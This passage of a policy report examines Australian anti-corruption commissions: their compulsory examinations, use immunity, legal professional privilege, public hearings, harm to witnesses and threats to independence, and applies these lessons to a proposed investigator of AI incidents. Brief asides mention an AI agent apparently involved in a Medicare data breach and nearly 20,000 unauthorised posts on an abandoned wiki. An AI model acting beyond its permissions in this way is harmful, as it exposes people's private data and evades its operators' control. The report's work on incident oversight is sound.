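Full investigations take much longer. In 2024–25, the commission finished nine investigations inherited from its predecessor, none within two years of their start. Another had begun in 2019–20 and was still open in June 2025, at least five years later. The ten investigations that the commission both started and completed are a weaker guide. It reported finishing all of them within two years, but it had existed for only two years, so none could have taken longer.

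State commissions have similar trouble with timeliness. Ng reports that the Victorian parliamentary committee, in a May 2025 report on performance in 2022–23, found that the state commission's main problem was missing its timeliness targets. The committee recommended revising the targets and asked the commission to report on whether it needed changes to the law. In New South Wales, the commission finished its public hearings on the former premier in November 2021 and published its report in June 2023.

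A former commissioner whom Ng interviewed admitted contributing to delays and said that commissions "simply have to do better". The commissioner blamed a tendency to appoint retired judges and leading barristers, who know how to examine evidence but not how to run an organisation.

Serving commissioners and their deputies reply that fairness takes time. One deputy commissioner told Ng that the commission may have to wait for an outside barrister to become available, and that the barrister's written submissions can take up to seven months. Everyone the report might criticise then gets a chance to respond, and a response can lead to further inquiries and another round of replies. Court challenges add to the delay, and a dispute over privileged documents held up one Victorian investigation for more than a year.

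Speed can also be a misleading measure. Deborah Glass, a former ombudsman, pointed out to Ng that an office can deal with complaints very quickly by investigating none of them. Tim Read, who chairs the Victorian committee, said that Operation Sandon, a long investigation into a Melbourne council, could sound like a failure because of its length but was probably a success.

These are reasonable explanations for a slow investigation or a late report. They are less convincing when a commission takes years to decide whether to begin, as happened with the grants referral, because at that stage there are no draft findings for anyone to respond to.

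### Choices for a body that receives AI incident reports

An AI investigator could not rely on the public for 94% of its reports, as the federal commission does, because outsiders see too little of what developers do. It would need to require reports from developers, and use its own-motion power more often to look for what they had missed. A "serious or systemic" threshold would work only if the body also kept and compared minor reports, since nearly 20,000 unauthorised posts on an abandoned wiki matter even though any one of them looks trivial. It would make more sense to define the remit by the incident than by crime or dishonesty, which would exclude incidents in which no person had done anything wrong. The body would probably have to send most cases back to the developer, but it should then be able to set conditions and check the work. Otherwise the result would be much like OpenAI's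 review of itself. Long investigations would be a particular problem, because the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before a five-year inquiry reported. Interim findings and early orders to preserve evidence would help, without denying anyone the chance to reply before the final report.

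## Compelling testimony and documents

OpenAI could choose which questions from members of Congress to answer, but an anti-corruption commission can summon witnesses and question them under oath. A witness who refuses to answer commits a crime, even if a truthful answer would be incriminating. To protect witnesses, the law restricts how prosecutors can use their answers. Most arguments about compulsory powers are about whether this protection is enough.

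### A compulsory examination, step by step

In New South Wales, the Independent Commission Against Corruption can question a witness at a private hearing, called a compulsory examination. The rules are in the Independent Commission Against Corruption Act 1988, and *Audit of the welfare of witnesses and other people* (Furness, 2023) summarises many of them. Gail Furness is the commission's inspector, the independent officer who reviews how it uses its powers.

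Suppose the commission suspects that a procurement manager in a government department has taken money from a contractor. Before summoning her, it must be satisfied that examining her is in the public interest. The summons tells her when to appear and can require her to bring documents. She has a right to know the nature of the allegation by the time questioning starts, and the commission must give her a reasonable opportunity to have a lawyer.

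She also commits an offence if she discloses information about the summons that is likely to prejudice the investigation. The commission can separately direct that her evidence, and the fact that she gave it, be kept confidential. She may still speak to a doctor or psychologist to get treatment or counselling. In the federal system, the commissioner imposes secrecy by adding a notation to the summons. The Parliament of Victoria Integrity and Oversight Committee describes this as leaving the commissioner considerable discretion.

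At the hearing, she takes an oath or makes an affirmation. The commission does not have to follow a court's rules of evidence. When it asks whether the contractor paid her, she cannot refuse on the ground that the answer would incriminate her, but she can object and then answer. The objection gives her use immunity, so prosecutors generally cannot use the answer as evidence against her. The commissioner can declare that one objection covers all her evidence, so that she does not have to object to every question. The federal act does not require an objection, because the section that removes the right to refuse also grants the immunity.

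In New South Wales, a witness who refuses to answer faces up to two years in prison, and one who knowingly gives false or misleading evidence faces up to five. Use immunity does not cover lying to the commission, so prosecutors can use the transcript to prove that a witness lied. Refusing to answer and giving false evidence are also offences under the federal act.

Afterwards, the commission can give prosecutors any evidence that a court might admit. As Furness explained to Ng, the commission's reports cannot recommend prosecuting a named person, and it has to ask the Director of Public Prosecutions for advice instead. Her own compelled answers are of little use at her trial, so prosecutors would need bank records, messages or another witness.

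### Notices, searches and interception

To get other evidence, the New South Wales commission can demand a written statement from a public authority or official, and can require anyone to produce documents or other things. Its staff can enter public premises to inspect and copy documents, but the commission needs a search warrant to enter a private home or company office.

It can also work covertly. With the right warrant or approval, it can intercept telephone calls, obtain stored messages, use surveillance devices and false identities, and run operations that would otherwise be unlawful. Investigators have reason to do this before issuing a summons, because a suspect who receives one learns of the investigation.

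McMillan, of the Australian Capital Territory's commission, told Ng that covert surveillance is often the main way of detecting corruption. He described seizing the smartphones of everyone under summons as they walked into the hearing room, and downloading the contents. He thinks an ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies and relies on informal dealings with them, should not have such powers.

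Tasmania's commission cannot intercept calls, and it has had trouble accessing the phones and laptops of ministers and members of parliament who have claimed parliamentary privilege over them. The federal and New South Wales commissions have written agreements with their parliaments on how to handle such claims.

In *National Anti-Corruption Commission Bills 2022* (2022), the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession nationally, argues that only judges of superior courts should issue surveillance warrants, or at least the most intrusive ones. The Law Council supported creating the federal commission but objected to many of the details. It had only two and a half weeks to respond to the bills and called its views preliminary.

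### An answer that leads to a document

Use immunity protects less than a witness might expect. Suppose the commission asks the procurement manager where the contractor's money went. She objects, then answers that the contractor paid it into her brother's bank account and that their written agreement is in a rented storage unit. The commission gets a warrant, opens the unit and finds the agreement.

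Prosecutors cannot use her answer at her trial. Under use immunity alone, they can use the agreement, even though nobody would have looked in the storage unit without her answer. Derivative use immunity would also keep out the agreement. If investigators had already learned about the unit from the contractor's emails, prosecutors could use the agreement under either rule, because investigators would not have needed her answer to find it.

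Australian commissions generally offer only use immunity, whereas the US Constitution also requires derivative use immunity when the government compels an incriminating answer. The Law Council wanted the federal commission to offer both, in civil as well as criminal proceedings, and to show that it had exhausted less coercive methods before compelling anyone to incriminate themselves. It also objected to an exception in the bill that allowed compelled answers to be used in proceedings to confiscate assets.

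The Law Council has a good argument about the storage unit. If the point of the privilege is that people shouldn't have to help convict themselves, telling investigators where to find the proof is a lot of help. But derivative use immunity would require prosecutors to show where each piece of evidence came from, perhaps years later, and would give a guilty witness a reason to mention as many documents as possible.

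Neither immunity protects everyone. The procurement manager's immunity does not cover the contractor, and she could later testify against him. The High Court of Australia held in *Environment Protection Authority v Caltex* (1993) that companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination, so a company would have no privilege to give up.

Robert Redlich, a former head of Victoria's commission, points out in *Submission to the Victorian Parliamentary Integrity and Oversight Committee* (2025) that the commission can override the privilege against self-incrimination in a full investigation but not in a preliminary inquiry, when it is deciding whether to investigate. He says that a person can lawfully withhold a document at that earlier stage because it is incriminating, and that the document is then more likely to disappear. He wants parliament to remove the privilege there too, with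 the same use immunity.

### When compelled evidence damages a trial

Keeping an answer out of evidence may not be enough to make a trial fair. Two High Court cases show why. Both involved bodies that investigate organised crime and have powers similar to those of anti-corruption commissions.

In *X7 v Australian Crime Commission* (2013), police had charged a man with serious drug offences. While he was in custody, the federal crime commission summoned him and questioned him about the subject of the charges. He answered at first and then refused, and the examiner told him he would face a further charge for refusing. The law gave him use immunity, and the commission could keep his answers from the prosecutors.

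The court held, by three judges to two, that the commission had no power to ask those questions. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case without the accused's help. The accused can wait to see how strong that case is before deciding whether to give evidence, what to dispute and what to suggest to witnesses. The majority thought that someone who had already given a full account under oath could no longer make those choices freely, even if the prosecutors never saw the account. They said parliament had to use clear words if it wanted to change the trial process that much. The two dissenting judges thought that the existing protections were enough.

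*Lee v The Queen* (2014) concerned compelled testimony that reached prosecutors. The New South Wales Crime Commission had compelled a father and son to answer questions. The law required it to restrict publication of their evidence where publication might prejudice a fair trial, but the police and the prosecution still received the transcripts. A court later convicted both men of drug and firearms offences.

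The High Court unanimously quashed the convictions and ordered a new trial. Prosecutors had not shown the transcripts to the jury, but had learned from them in advance what the accused might say in their defence. The court did not require the two men to show that this had made a practical difference, because they had not received the kind of trial the law entitled them to.

Because of these cases, any body that compels answers and also hopes for prosecutions has to control who reads a transcript as well as who can use it in court. One email that sends a transcript to the wrong person could undo a conviction years later. Waiting until after the trial to question a defendant is safer, but it can delay the public account by years.

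*X7* left parliament free to grant the power in clearer terms, and the 2022 federal bill did so. The bill allowed the commission to question people who faced charges, or were about to, on the subject of those charges, and to give some of the resulting material to prosecutors. The Law Council wanted both powers removed and questioning delayed until the charges were resolved. It was concerned that a commission set up to find facts could become part of the prosecution.

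### Documents that belong to lawyers and clients

Legal professional privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients so that people can seek advice frankly. If investigators can override this privilege, it is harder to offer a fair safeguard in return than it is with the privilege against self-incrimination. A court can refuse to admit a compelled answer as evidence, but an investigator who has read a lawyer's advice will still know what it says.

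Australian laws treat legal professional privilege very differently. In New South Wales, a witness at a hearing generally cannot rely on it, except for advice about appearing before the commission. The 2022 federal bill also overrode it at hearings and in response to notices to produce. The Law Council wanted to restore the privilege and have a court or another independent party decide disputes about it. Failing that, the Council wanted the law to protect privileged material from disclosure in the commission's reports. Ng instead recommends that commissions have the power to override the privilege and to rule on claims.

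Victoria keeps the privilege, and its commission cannot rule on claims to it. When a witness claims privilege over a document or an answer, the commission must withdraw its demand or apply to the Supreme Court within seven days. Until the court decides, the commission cannot have the document or pursue the question. Redlich complains that this applies "no matter how ridiculous the claim may be".

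In his main example, as he described it to Ng, the commission had seized a computer and its owner claimed privilege over thousands of documents. The commission went to the Supreme Court, but the judge was reluctant to treat the case as urgent once it was clear how many documents were in dispute. According to Redlich's submission, the claim took "well over a year" to resolve, and the court upheld it for "some 30 or so" documents. This suggests that nearly all the documents withheld during the delay were not privileged, but without the court the commission might have read the 30 or so that were.

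Redlich wants Victoria to follow the procedure that royal commissions generally use:

1. The commissioner rules at once on whether the claim is reasonably arguable.
2. If the commissioner rejects it, the person gets a reasonable time to apply to the Supreme Court.
3. The person must persuade a judge to stop the commission from proceeding until the court decides the claim.

Victoria's commission and its inspector both accepted that such a change could reduce delays from weak claims. But the commission warned that it would put significant responsibility and cost on claimants, and could make it harder for poorer people to go to court. The Law Institute of Victoria, which represents the state's solicitors, expected the change to save little time and thought only judges should decide claims of legal professional privilege.

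The Parliament of Victoria Integrity and Oversight Committee was also unpersuaded. It noted that the commission can already withdraw a demand and that a case takes the court just as long whichever side brings it. It concluded that such a change should happen only if "completely necessary" and did not recommend one.

The committee's point about timing is correct for claims that reach a full hearing, but it does not address the claims Redlich has in mind. A person can now stop the questioning by making a hopeless claim, which the commission must then challenge. Under his proposal, some people would presumably give up the claim rather than pay a lawyer to defend it before a judge. Cost is still a serious concern for an ordinary witness, but much less so for a large company, which can afford to go to court and has more documents over which to claim privilege.

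### How often commissions compel answers

John Hatzistergos, chief commissioner in New South Wales, told the Integrity and Oversight Committee's *Inquiry into the Adequacy of the Legislative Framework* (2025) that his commission had held about 131 compulsory examinations in the previous year, and had sat for about 31 days in a single public inquiry. He cautioned against comparing the two numbers, because many private examinations can contribute to one inquiry.

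He told Ng that the commission receives around 3,500 matters a year. Even if every examination had concerned a different matter, the examinations would have covered fewer than 4% of them, and the real share must be smaller. Compulsion is therefore rare compared with the number of complaints, but the people it affects may receive several notices and summonses during one investigation.

At the other extreme, the Northern Territory's commission interviewed nobody for a whole year, according to NT Independent's *ICAC did not interview a single person last financial year*. The acting commissioner, Naomi Loudon, said that renovations had closed the hearing room for three months, and that the commissioner had concentrated on getting material voluntarily and building cooperative relationships. She also mentioned witnesses' welfare. Three months of building work does not explain a year without interviews,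 so the preference for cooperation was probably the main reason.

### Why commissioners want these powers

Everyone Ng interviewed agreed that commissions need strong coercive powers. Most of them had a stake in such bodies, so their reasons deserve more weight than the fact that they all agreed.

Hatzistergos gave the Victorian committee much the same reason for compulsory powers as Greiner had in 1988, that corruption is private and consensual. He also told Ng that a defendant in court can decline to give evidence, but his commission can make people testify and find out what happened, though often in a form that a court would not admit. This is a good argument for using compulsion to establish facts, but a weaker one for using it to get convictions, since immunity and the *Lee* ruling make compelled testimony awkward for prosecutors.

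Testimony also tends to supplement other evidence. Redlich told Ng that his commission usually had strong material before a public hearing, such as emails, text messages, recorded conversations and surveillance. A commission in that position may need testimony mainly to explain what the documents mean or to learn who else was involved. This makes the Law Council's proposal to try less coercive methods first seem more practical.

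### Harm to witnesses

Some people investigated or questioned by commissions have died by suicide. Furness began her audit after the New South Wales commission told her in 2022 that a witness had taken his own life after giving evidence at a public inquiry. She then learned that another had died in 2018, before he was due to attend a compulsory examination. During the audit, she heard of a third, who had died some months after a compulsory examination. A fourth witness had gone to a mental health facility for assessment because of concerns about his welfare.

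Furness examined whether the commission had followed its own procedures. She did not investigate the causes of the deaths, which was the coroner's job, or whether the commission should have acted differently in each case. Her findings therefore do not show that questioning caused the deaths, and being under investigation is distressing in itself. But two of the three people had attended or were about to attend private examinations, so holding a hearing in private does not remove the danger.

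The Victorian Inspectorate's *Welfare of witnesses in IBAC investigations* examines two incidents involving witnesses in investigations by IBAC, the state's anti-corruption commission. Both were raised with the inspectorate in 2016. One witness had attempted suicide, and the commission had questioned another while her mental state was significantly impaired. The inspectorate traced both incidents to failures in the commission's policies and procedures.

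Waiting for findings can also harm people under investigation. A South Australian police chief superintendent took his own life in 2019 after waiting more than three months for draft findings, according to InDaily's *Parliamentary ICAC inquiry fires salvo at SA Police noncompliance* (2021). The investigation ended without a formal finding of maladministration against him. A parliamentary committee suggested that the state's inspector could consider compensation for people harmed by failed investigations and prosecutions, and for their families.

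Hatzistergos told the Victorian committee that the New South Wales commission has since appointed a witness welfare officer and trained its staff in mental health. It can refer witnesses to an outside agency for help, and in one public inquiry he banned publication of a witness's name. Not everyone thinks this is enough. AAP's *Corruption watchdog urged to better protect witnesses* reports that at least two of the people who died came from the Chinese Australian community, and that Furness called for more cultural understanding. Jason Li, a Sydney member of parliament, said another person had died within months of Furness's audit.

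Secrecy rules can make the strain worse by limiting whom a witness can talk to. The rules help prevent suspects from destroying evidence or pressuring others, and they can spare people who turn out to be innocent from having others know they were investigated. But exceptions to the rules can leave gaps. In New South Wales, a person who has to give evidence may tell a doctor or psychologist about the summons, but Furness noted that this exception does not cover someone who only has to produce a document or a written statement.

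Victoria's exceptions are broader. A person who receives a confidentiality notice can usually tell a spouse or partner, an employer, a health practitioner or a union, as well as a lawyer. The notice can last five years, and breaking it is a crime. Complainants can also fall under overlapping secrecy rules in three acts. In the Integrity and Oversight Committee's *IBAC public transcript 22 September 2025* (2025), the commission called the rules "unnecessarily confusing and conflicting" and said that they cause distress.

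The committee recommended letting the commission authorise particular disclosures so it could help distressed witnesses not covered by existing exceptions. It also recommended extending confidentiality notices to the subjects of preliminary inquiries. The Law Institute supported the extension as a way to protect reputations. Transparency International Australia, an anti-corruption group, warned that wider secrecy could discourage witnesses, whistleblowers and journalists from seeking lawful advice.

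### Checks on the use of the powers

Victoria's commission must normally give a witness at least seven days' notice of an examination. It must tell its inspector about the summons, with reasons, within three days of issuing it. The inspector also gets a copy of every confidentiality notice. Ng recommends requiring every commission to report to an inspector when it uses a coercive power.

The people who do this reporting do not always think it is worth the work. In August 2023, Victoria's ombudsman, whose office has some coercive powers, told parliament that the office got little value from the inspector's reviews compared with the burden of supplying the material. The Victorian Inspectorate's *Compliance case study on the use and oversight of coercive powers* (2024) responds that a decision to use such a power affects people's rights and welfare so much that an independent body ought to oversee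 it.

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth and Australian Capital Territory ombudsman, reviews the use of covert powers by law enforcement and integrity bodies. He told Ng that he had seen nothing to suggest they were deliberately overusing the powers, but that they could always keep better records of their decisions. Those records matter because a person whose calls a commission has intercepted may never know they had anything to complain about.

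## Public hearings, published findings and their results

Commissions question most witnesses in private. They may then publish a report, and some can question witnesses again in public. Public questioning is probably the most disputed practice of Australian commissions, because it can end a career before anyone has made a finding.

### When a hearing can be public

The legal tests vary a great deal between governments:

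| Commission | When it can hold a hearing in public |
|---|---|
| New South Wales | When it is in the public interest, after weighing the privacy of the people affected |
| Queensland | When a closed hearing would be contrary to the public interest |
| Federal | When there are exceptional circumstances and it is in the public interest |
| Victoria | When there are exceptional circumstances, it is in the public interest, it would not unreasonably damage anyone's reputation, safety or wellbeing, and the conduct may be serious or systemic |
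| South Australia | Never |

In New South Wales, the chief commissioner and at least one of the two other commissioners must agree to a public inquiry. John Hatzistergos, the chief commissioner, told the Integrity and Oversight Committee that all three had agreed every time since parliament introduced this rule about ten years ago. Even there, less than 1% of the matters the commission receives lead to a public inquiry.

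The federal test is in the National Anti-Corruption Commission Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2022). The act lists factors the commissioner may consider, such as how serious the corruption could be, unfair harm to reputations and the benefits of exposing corruption, but the commissioner decides what is exceptional. Helen Haines, an independent member of parliament, told Ng that the commissioner, Paul Brereton, replied "we will know it when we see it" when she asked for his definition.

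By October 2025, more than two years after it opened, the federal commission had not held a public hearing. Its deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, said that staff were trained and ready but "we just don't have the right matter", according to The New Daily (2025). Critics blame the legal test for holding one. The Australia Institute's *The importance of public hearings* (2022) called that test "a key point of contention among integrity experts" when the bill was before parliament. Brereton told Ng that he would have preferred the words "special circumstances", but that he would not have held any of the commission's hearings in public even without the stricter test. If so, appointing a different commissioner might have done more to bring about public hearings than changing the law.

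Victoria's test has more conditions, and a reluctant witness can dispute each one (AustLII). Stephen O'Bryan held five series of public hearings as head of the state's commission. He told Ng that litigation delayed one of them, about the police, for nearly two years, until the police union lost its last challenge in the High Court. By then the matter was "relatively stale". In September 2025 the commission asked the state parliament to remove the requirement for exceptional circumstances (Parliament of Victoria 2025).

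### The Berejiklian investigation

Gladys Berejiklian became premier of New South Wales in January 2017. She was in an undisclosed relationship with Daryl Maguire, a member of parliament from her party, the Liberals. The state's commission was investigating whether Maguire had used his position for private profit, and in October 2020 it called Berejiklian as a witness at a public hearing. She revealed the relationship there and stayed on as premier.

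On 1 October 2021 the commission announced more public hearings, this time about Berejiklian's own conduct, and she announced her resignation the same day. The hearings ran from 18 October to 1 November. In June 2023 the commission reported that she had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by taking part in decisions about public money for two projects that Maguire was promoting in his electorate, without disclosing her relationship with him. The projects were a building for a clay-target shooting association and a music conservatorium. The commission also found that she had failed to report her suspicions about Maguire, which the law required her to do. Berejiklian said she had always worked in the public interest.

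Nobody prosecuted her, and the commission decided not to ask the Director of Public Prosecutions for advice about charging her, although it did decide to ask about Maguire. She challenged the report in the state's Court of Appeal, arguing among other things that the retired judge who ran the hearings had kept working on the report after her appointment as commissioner expired. The court dismissed the challenge two to one in July 2024. It could decide only whether the commission had acted lawfully, not whether she was corrupt.

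Berejiklian therefore left office almost 21 months before the commission made any finding against her. Scott Morrison, then the Liberal prime minister, called the commission a "kangaroo court" and said she had been "done over by a bad process". David Bartlett, a former Labor premier of Tasmania, told Ng that he had watched her hearings "as a form of sport or entertainment" and thought most other viewers were doing the same.

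Their objection has some merit, because a right of reply to a draft report is little help to someone who has already resigned. But voters have a strong claim to know about a premier's conflict of interest over public money. If the commission had worked in private on the same timetable, it would have reported three months after the March 2023 state election.

### What 58 interviewees thought

Ng asked about public hearings in her study for the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG). She recruited people directly and through referrals, held loosely structured interviews and sorted the answers by theme. Of the 58 interviewees, 55 favoured some power to hold public hearings, and the three who opposed it were all politicians.

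The sample consists mostly of insiders. Ng's breakdown includes 23 current or former commissioners and deputies, nine members of parliament, six former premiers, five ombudsmen, four inspectors and three former attorneys-general, but it has no category for people whom a commission has investigated. The figure of 55 also covers very different opinions. The supporters include both Brereton, who is "pretty comfortable" with the federal restrictions, and Michael Adams of the Australian Capital Territory's commission, who thinks hearings should be public unless there is a reason to close them.

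The supporters' best evidence for public hearings comes from O'Bryan, who said that during each of his five series of hearings there was a noticeable increase in tips from whistleblowers and the public, some about the case and some about other matters. A private hearing cannot produce this effect, because nobody outside knows it is happening.

Robert Redlich, who later ran the same commission, argued that publicity also makes findings harder to misrepresent. After public hearings in the Operation Watts investigation, the premier promised to carry out every recommendation. Operation Daintree took place in private and made many adverse findings about officials, ministers and their advisers, but Redlich says the premier gave the public the impression that there were none. Redlich acknowledged that the cases also differed because Watts had given the premier a chance to get rid of a minister from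 a rival faction.

Evidence that hearings educate or deter officials is weaker. Hatzistergos told Ng that about 4,100 people a day watch his commission's live stream. But when the Victorian committee asked whether anyone had studied the educational effect, he was not sure his commission had. He said the commission had moved away from expecting officials to absorb lessons from inquiries "through a process of osmosis" and now teaches them directly.

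### Harm to reputations and trials

Brereton thinks making people incriminate themselves in public is a very serious step, and that most witnesses are more forthcoming in private. Kilgour added that publicity can endanger a prosecution, because defendants may argue that they can no longer get a fair jury. Her example was a New South Wales trial of Eddie Obeid, a former minister, which a court postponed for at least six months after the commission published a report.

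She also recalled a person who died by suicide after appearing at a public hearing in Victoria and waiting for the outcome. Ng and Gray describe the controversy after Amanda Stapledon, a former councillor, died during Operation Sandon, the Melbourne council investigation.

Defenders of public hearings reply that commissions hold them only when the evidence is already strong. Helen Murrell, a New South Wales commissioner, told Ng that she was sceptical of public inquiries when she started the job but now thought any damage to a reputation "was probably something that was going to happen anyway". That may be true of the main suspects, but it is less reassuring for other witnesses, and IBAC, Victoria's commission, says most of the witnesses it examines are not suspected of wrongdoing.

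Private hearings can cause distrust too. John McMillan, as ombudsman in New South Wales, ran a large investigation into a police operation without public hearings, and critics attacked its secrecy for four years. In SBS's *ICAC hearings must be public*, Megan Latham, then the state's anti-corruption commissioner, warned that ending public inquiries would allow abuses of power. She was responding to the commission's inspector, who wanted private hearings to protect reputations.

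Some commissions have found ways to reduce the harm. Adams has broadcast a witness's voice without the picture. The New South Wales commission can suppress the names of minor figures, or turn off the live stream and publish a transcript later. Western Australia's commission generally does not question its main suspect in public. According to John McKechnie, its former head, it has instead publicly questioned department heads who were not suspected of misconduct about how misconduct had happened in their departments and what they were doing about it.

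### What a report can say about a person

A federal investigation report must give the commissioner's findings or opinions and summarise the evidence for them. If the commissioner concludes that someone under investigation did not act corruptly, the report must say so. To protect a witness's reputation, it can also state that the witness was not the subject of any findings. A finding of corrupt conduct does not count as a finding that the person committed a crime.

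In 2024 the High Court of Australia ruled that when Victoria's commission invites people to respond to criticism before publication, it must disclose the substance of the evidence behind that criticism. The commission need not hand over all the transcripts and documents.

A person in New South Wales has few options once a finding against them is published. In *Problems with the NSW ICAC*, the Rule of Law Institute of Australia objects that nobody can appeal a finding on its merits, and that a finding stands even if a court later acquits the person. The institute, which campaigns against what it considers the commission's overreach, wants a procedure for clearing the names of people who were acquitted or never charged.

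An acquittal does not necessarily mean the commission was wrong, because it may have relied on testimony that a criminal court would exclude. Clearing everyone who was never charged would remove the findings against Berejiklian without anyone re-examining them. An appeal on the merits would address the institute's complaint better, although it would prolong investigations that are already slow.

### The Carne ruling

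Australian commissions had published reports on individual cases for decades before the High Court found that one of them had no power to do so. Peter Carne, a former Public Trustee of Queensland, went to court to stop the state's Crime and Corruption Commission from publishing a report about him after its investigation had not led to criminal charges.

In *Crime and Corruption Commission v Carne* (2023), the High Court ruled in Carne's favour. It held that the commission could report in general terms on how it performed its corruption work, but that no part of its act let it report publicly on an individual corruption matter. The commission said the ruling left 32 earlier investigation reports and 256 other public statements, going back 26 years, without a legal basis.

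The Queensland government ordered an independent review. After a change of government in October 2024, parliament passed a law in 2025 that gave the commission the power to publish findings it had thought it already had. For about two years, the commission could investigate corruption but could not tell the public what it had found in a particular case. A law creating a new investigator would need to state the power to publish as clearly as the power to compel evidence.

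### What happens after a report

Commissions cannot convict or dismiss anyone, so the results of their work depend on prosecutors, employers and parliaments. No reliable national total exists for the prosecutions or reforms that followed their reports, but Ng gives examples of each:

- In Western Australia, courts convicted two senior health managers and several contractors after the commission investigated a Perth health service. The government tightened its audit rules after that case and another in which an official had defrauded the state of about $21 million.
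- In the Northern Territory, the police commissioner resigned in March 2025 after an investigation into conflicts of interest in recruitment.
- In Victoria, parliament created a new integrity body for its own members, as Operation Watts had recommended.
- In New South Wales, the government agreed to set up a system for barring companies from public contracts after an investigation into a council and the state transport agency.

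The Rule of Law Institute puts the average gap between a New South Wales public inquiry and a criminal sentence at nearly four years, and says it sometimes exceeds seven. Use immunity contributes to the delay because prosecutors have to build a case from other evidence.

People who appear before an inquiry can face consequences while it is still under way. South Africa's Madlanga Commission, a one-off inquiry into criminal influence over the police and prosecutors, heard from about 110 witnesses in its first year. SAnews' *Madlanga Commission marks one year since first hearings* (2026) quotes the commission's spokesperson saying that "numerous individuals" who appeared had already been arrested, charged or suspended, or had resigned.

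Agencies can easily accept recommendations and then forget them. In New South Wales, ministers and public authorities must respond to the commission's prevention recommendations within three months, then report on progress after 12 months and, if necessary, again a year later. A senior public servant told Ng that the deadlines help, though people still "drag the chain". Deborah Glass, a former ombudsman, thinks investigators often make too many recommendations in order to justify their work, and that agencies promise to consider them and then do nothing.

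### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody knows how much corruption there was to begin with, and most of the obvious measures are ambiguous. A fall in complaints could mean less corruption or less trust in the commission. More prosecutions could mean better detection or worse prevention. Gail Furness, the federal and New South Wales inspector, also thinks it is unfair to judge a commission by prosecutions because the commission does not decide whether to prosecute. Several other interviewees worried that a target for convictions would make commissions overzealous.

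Counting a commission's activities is easier than measuring their results, but it provides little information. One deputy commissioner told Ng that a talk to three people and an online session for 1,000 each count as one "engagement" towards an annual target of 100.

Almost all of Ng's interviewees thought that commissions had done good. Steve Thomas, a Western Australian member of parliament, said that without them most of the country would still look like Queensland in the 1980s. The economist John Quiggin (2026), however, argues in *The case for abolishing the NACC* that the federal commission has used extraordinary powers "for little or no benefit", though he admits that he takes very strong positions to make people think. Neither can show what would have happened without a commission. Tracking whether agencies carried out particular recommendations, and whether the same problem came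 back, would provide better evidence than either opinion.

### Publishing findings about AI

A full public account of an AI incident could help a competitor copy a training method or a criminal repeat an attack. The federal anti-corruption act has a procedure that could be adapted to this problem. Witnesses must give evidence in private if it would reveal information that the commissioner considers sensitive, and the commissioner must leave that information out of the main report. The commissioner must then write a second, protected report containing the omitted information and the reasons for leaving it out.

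In METR's reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies decided what to remove. Under the federal procedure, the commissioner decides after consulting any government agency the information concerns. An AI law could let developers object in the same way without giving them a veto.

Trade secrets and dangerous details would need different publication rules. A training method loses its commercial value as competitors catch up, so an investigator could publish it after a year or two. An attack technique may have to stay secret until owners of vulnerable systems have fixed them. Developers would also worry about people using published findings to sue them. Accident investigations carry less of this risk because courts generally cannot admit the investigators' conclusions as evidence.

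Many important questions would not involve either kind of secret. One is why OpenAI waited four weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach it had recorded. Its executives could appear at a public hearing to explain the delay, as department heads have appeared in Western Australia, while its engineers went through the agent's logs in private.

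## Independence and political retaliation

A commission that can question ministers in public and publish its findings will eventually embarrass the government that funds it. Australian laws are meant to protect commissions from retaliation. Parliamentary committees usually have a say in who leads a commission, commissioners serve fixed terms, and a statute defines what they may investigate, so ministers cannot choose their cases. These protections usually work. Everyone Ng interviewed agreed that commissions are independent of government in practice, and most said their budgets were stable.

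These protections are vulnerable because they are ordinary laws, which a government with a majority in parliament can change. Governments in New South Wales, Queensland, Western Australia and South Australia have all done so, and some of their reasons were good.

### Appointment: a commissioner named by statute

In Queensland, a parliamentary committee invites applications for the top job, shortlists candidates and interviews them. In Victoria and the federal system, the attorney-general nominates a candidate and a committee can only approve or veto the nominee. Tim Read, who chairs the Victorian committee, told Ng that its members do not learn who else applied, so they would probably use the veto only against someone clearly unsuitable. Helen Haines said the federal committee did not see candidates' full applications.

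A veto of this kind does not stop a government from choosing someone close to it. In October 2026, the federal Labor government chose Robert McClelland to lead the National Anti-Corruption Commission after Paul Brereton resigned. McClelland is a senior judge, but Doraisamy (2026) reports in *Former A-G McLelland to lead National Anti-Corruption Commission* that he is also a former attorney-general. He held that office in an earlier Labor government.

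Western Australia has stricter appointment rules. A panel chaired by the state's chief justice nominates candidates, and the government's choice then needs majority and bipartisan support on a parliamentary committee. It is the only state where a commissioner can serve a second term, so a commissioner seeking reappointment needs the approval of politicians whose colleagues he or she may be investigating.

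John McKechnie's first term as head of Western Australia's Corruption and Crime Commission (CCC) ended in April 2020. According to the WA Government's *John McKechnie QC reappointed CCC Commissioner* (2021), the Liberal member of the parliamentary committee considering his reappointment blocked it twice. McKechnie had been leading an investigation into former Liberal members of parliament over their allowances. The commission had no permanent head for about 15 months.

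The Labor government promised at the March 2021 election to reappoint John McKechnie, and won majorities in both houses. When a new committee also failed to agree, the government suspended the lower house's usual procedures to rush through a bill. Parliament of Western Australia's *Corruption, Crime and Misconduct Amendment Act 2021* (2021) has one substantive clause, which reappoints "John Roderick McKechnie" for five years despite the usual rule. The Border Mail reported that the opposition called this arrogance.

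McKechnie was probably a good choice. The nominating panel had twice called him the "outstanding nominee", and Steve Thomas, an opposition MP who objected to the "fairly blunt use of power", told Ng he had no personal problem with him. By then both parties had damaged the system. The Liberals had shown that a veto could leave a commission without a permanent head while it was investigating their former colleagues, and Labor had shown that a large enough majority could choose its own investigator. A non-renewable term would have avoided this dispute. For ordinary vacancies, a commissioner could stay on until parliament approves a successor, so nobody would have a reason to leave the post empty.

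### Tenure: abolishing the job

Most other Australian commissioners serve a non-renewable term of five to seven years. Brereton told Ng that seven years was about right for a non-renewable term. Robert Redlich preferred a short term because it encourages a commissioner to work quickly.

Fixed terms also need protection against dismissal. In New South Wales, the Governor can remove a commissioner only after a vote in both houses of parliament, according to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *The effectiveness of the financial arrangements and management practices* (2020). In 2016 the state government bypassed that vote by abolishing the position of sole commissioner, which Megan Latham held, and replacing it with a panel of three. Latham could apply for a place on the panel but was not guaranteed one.

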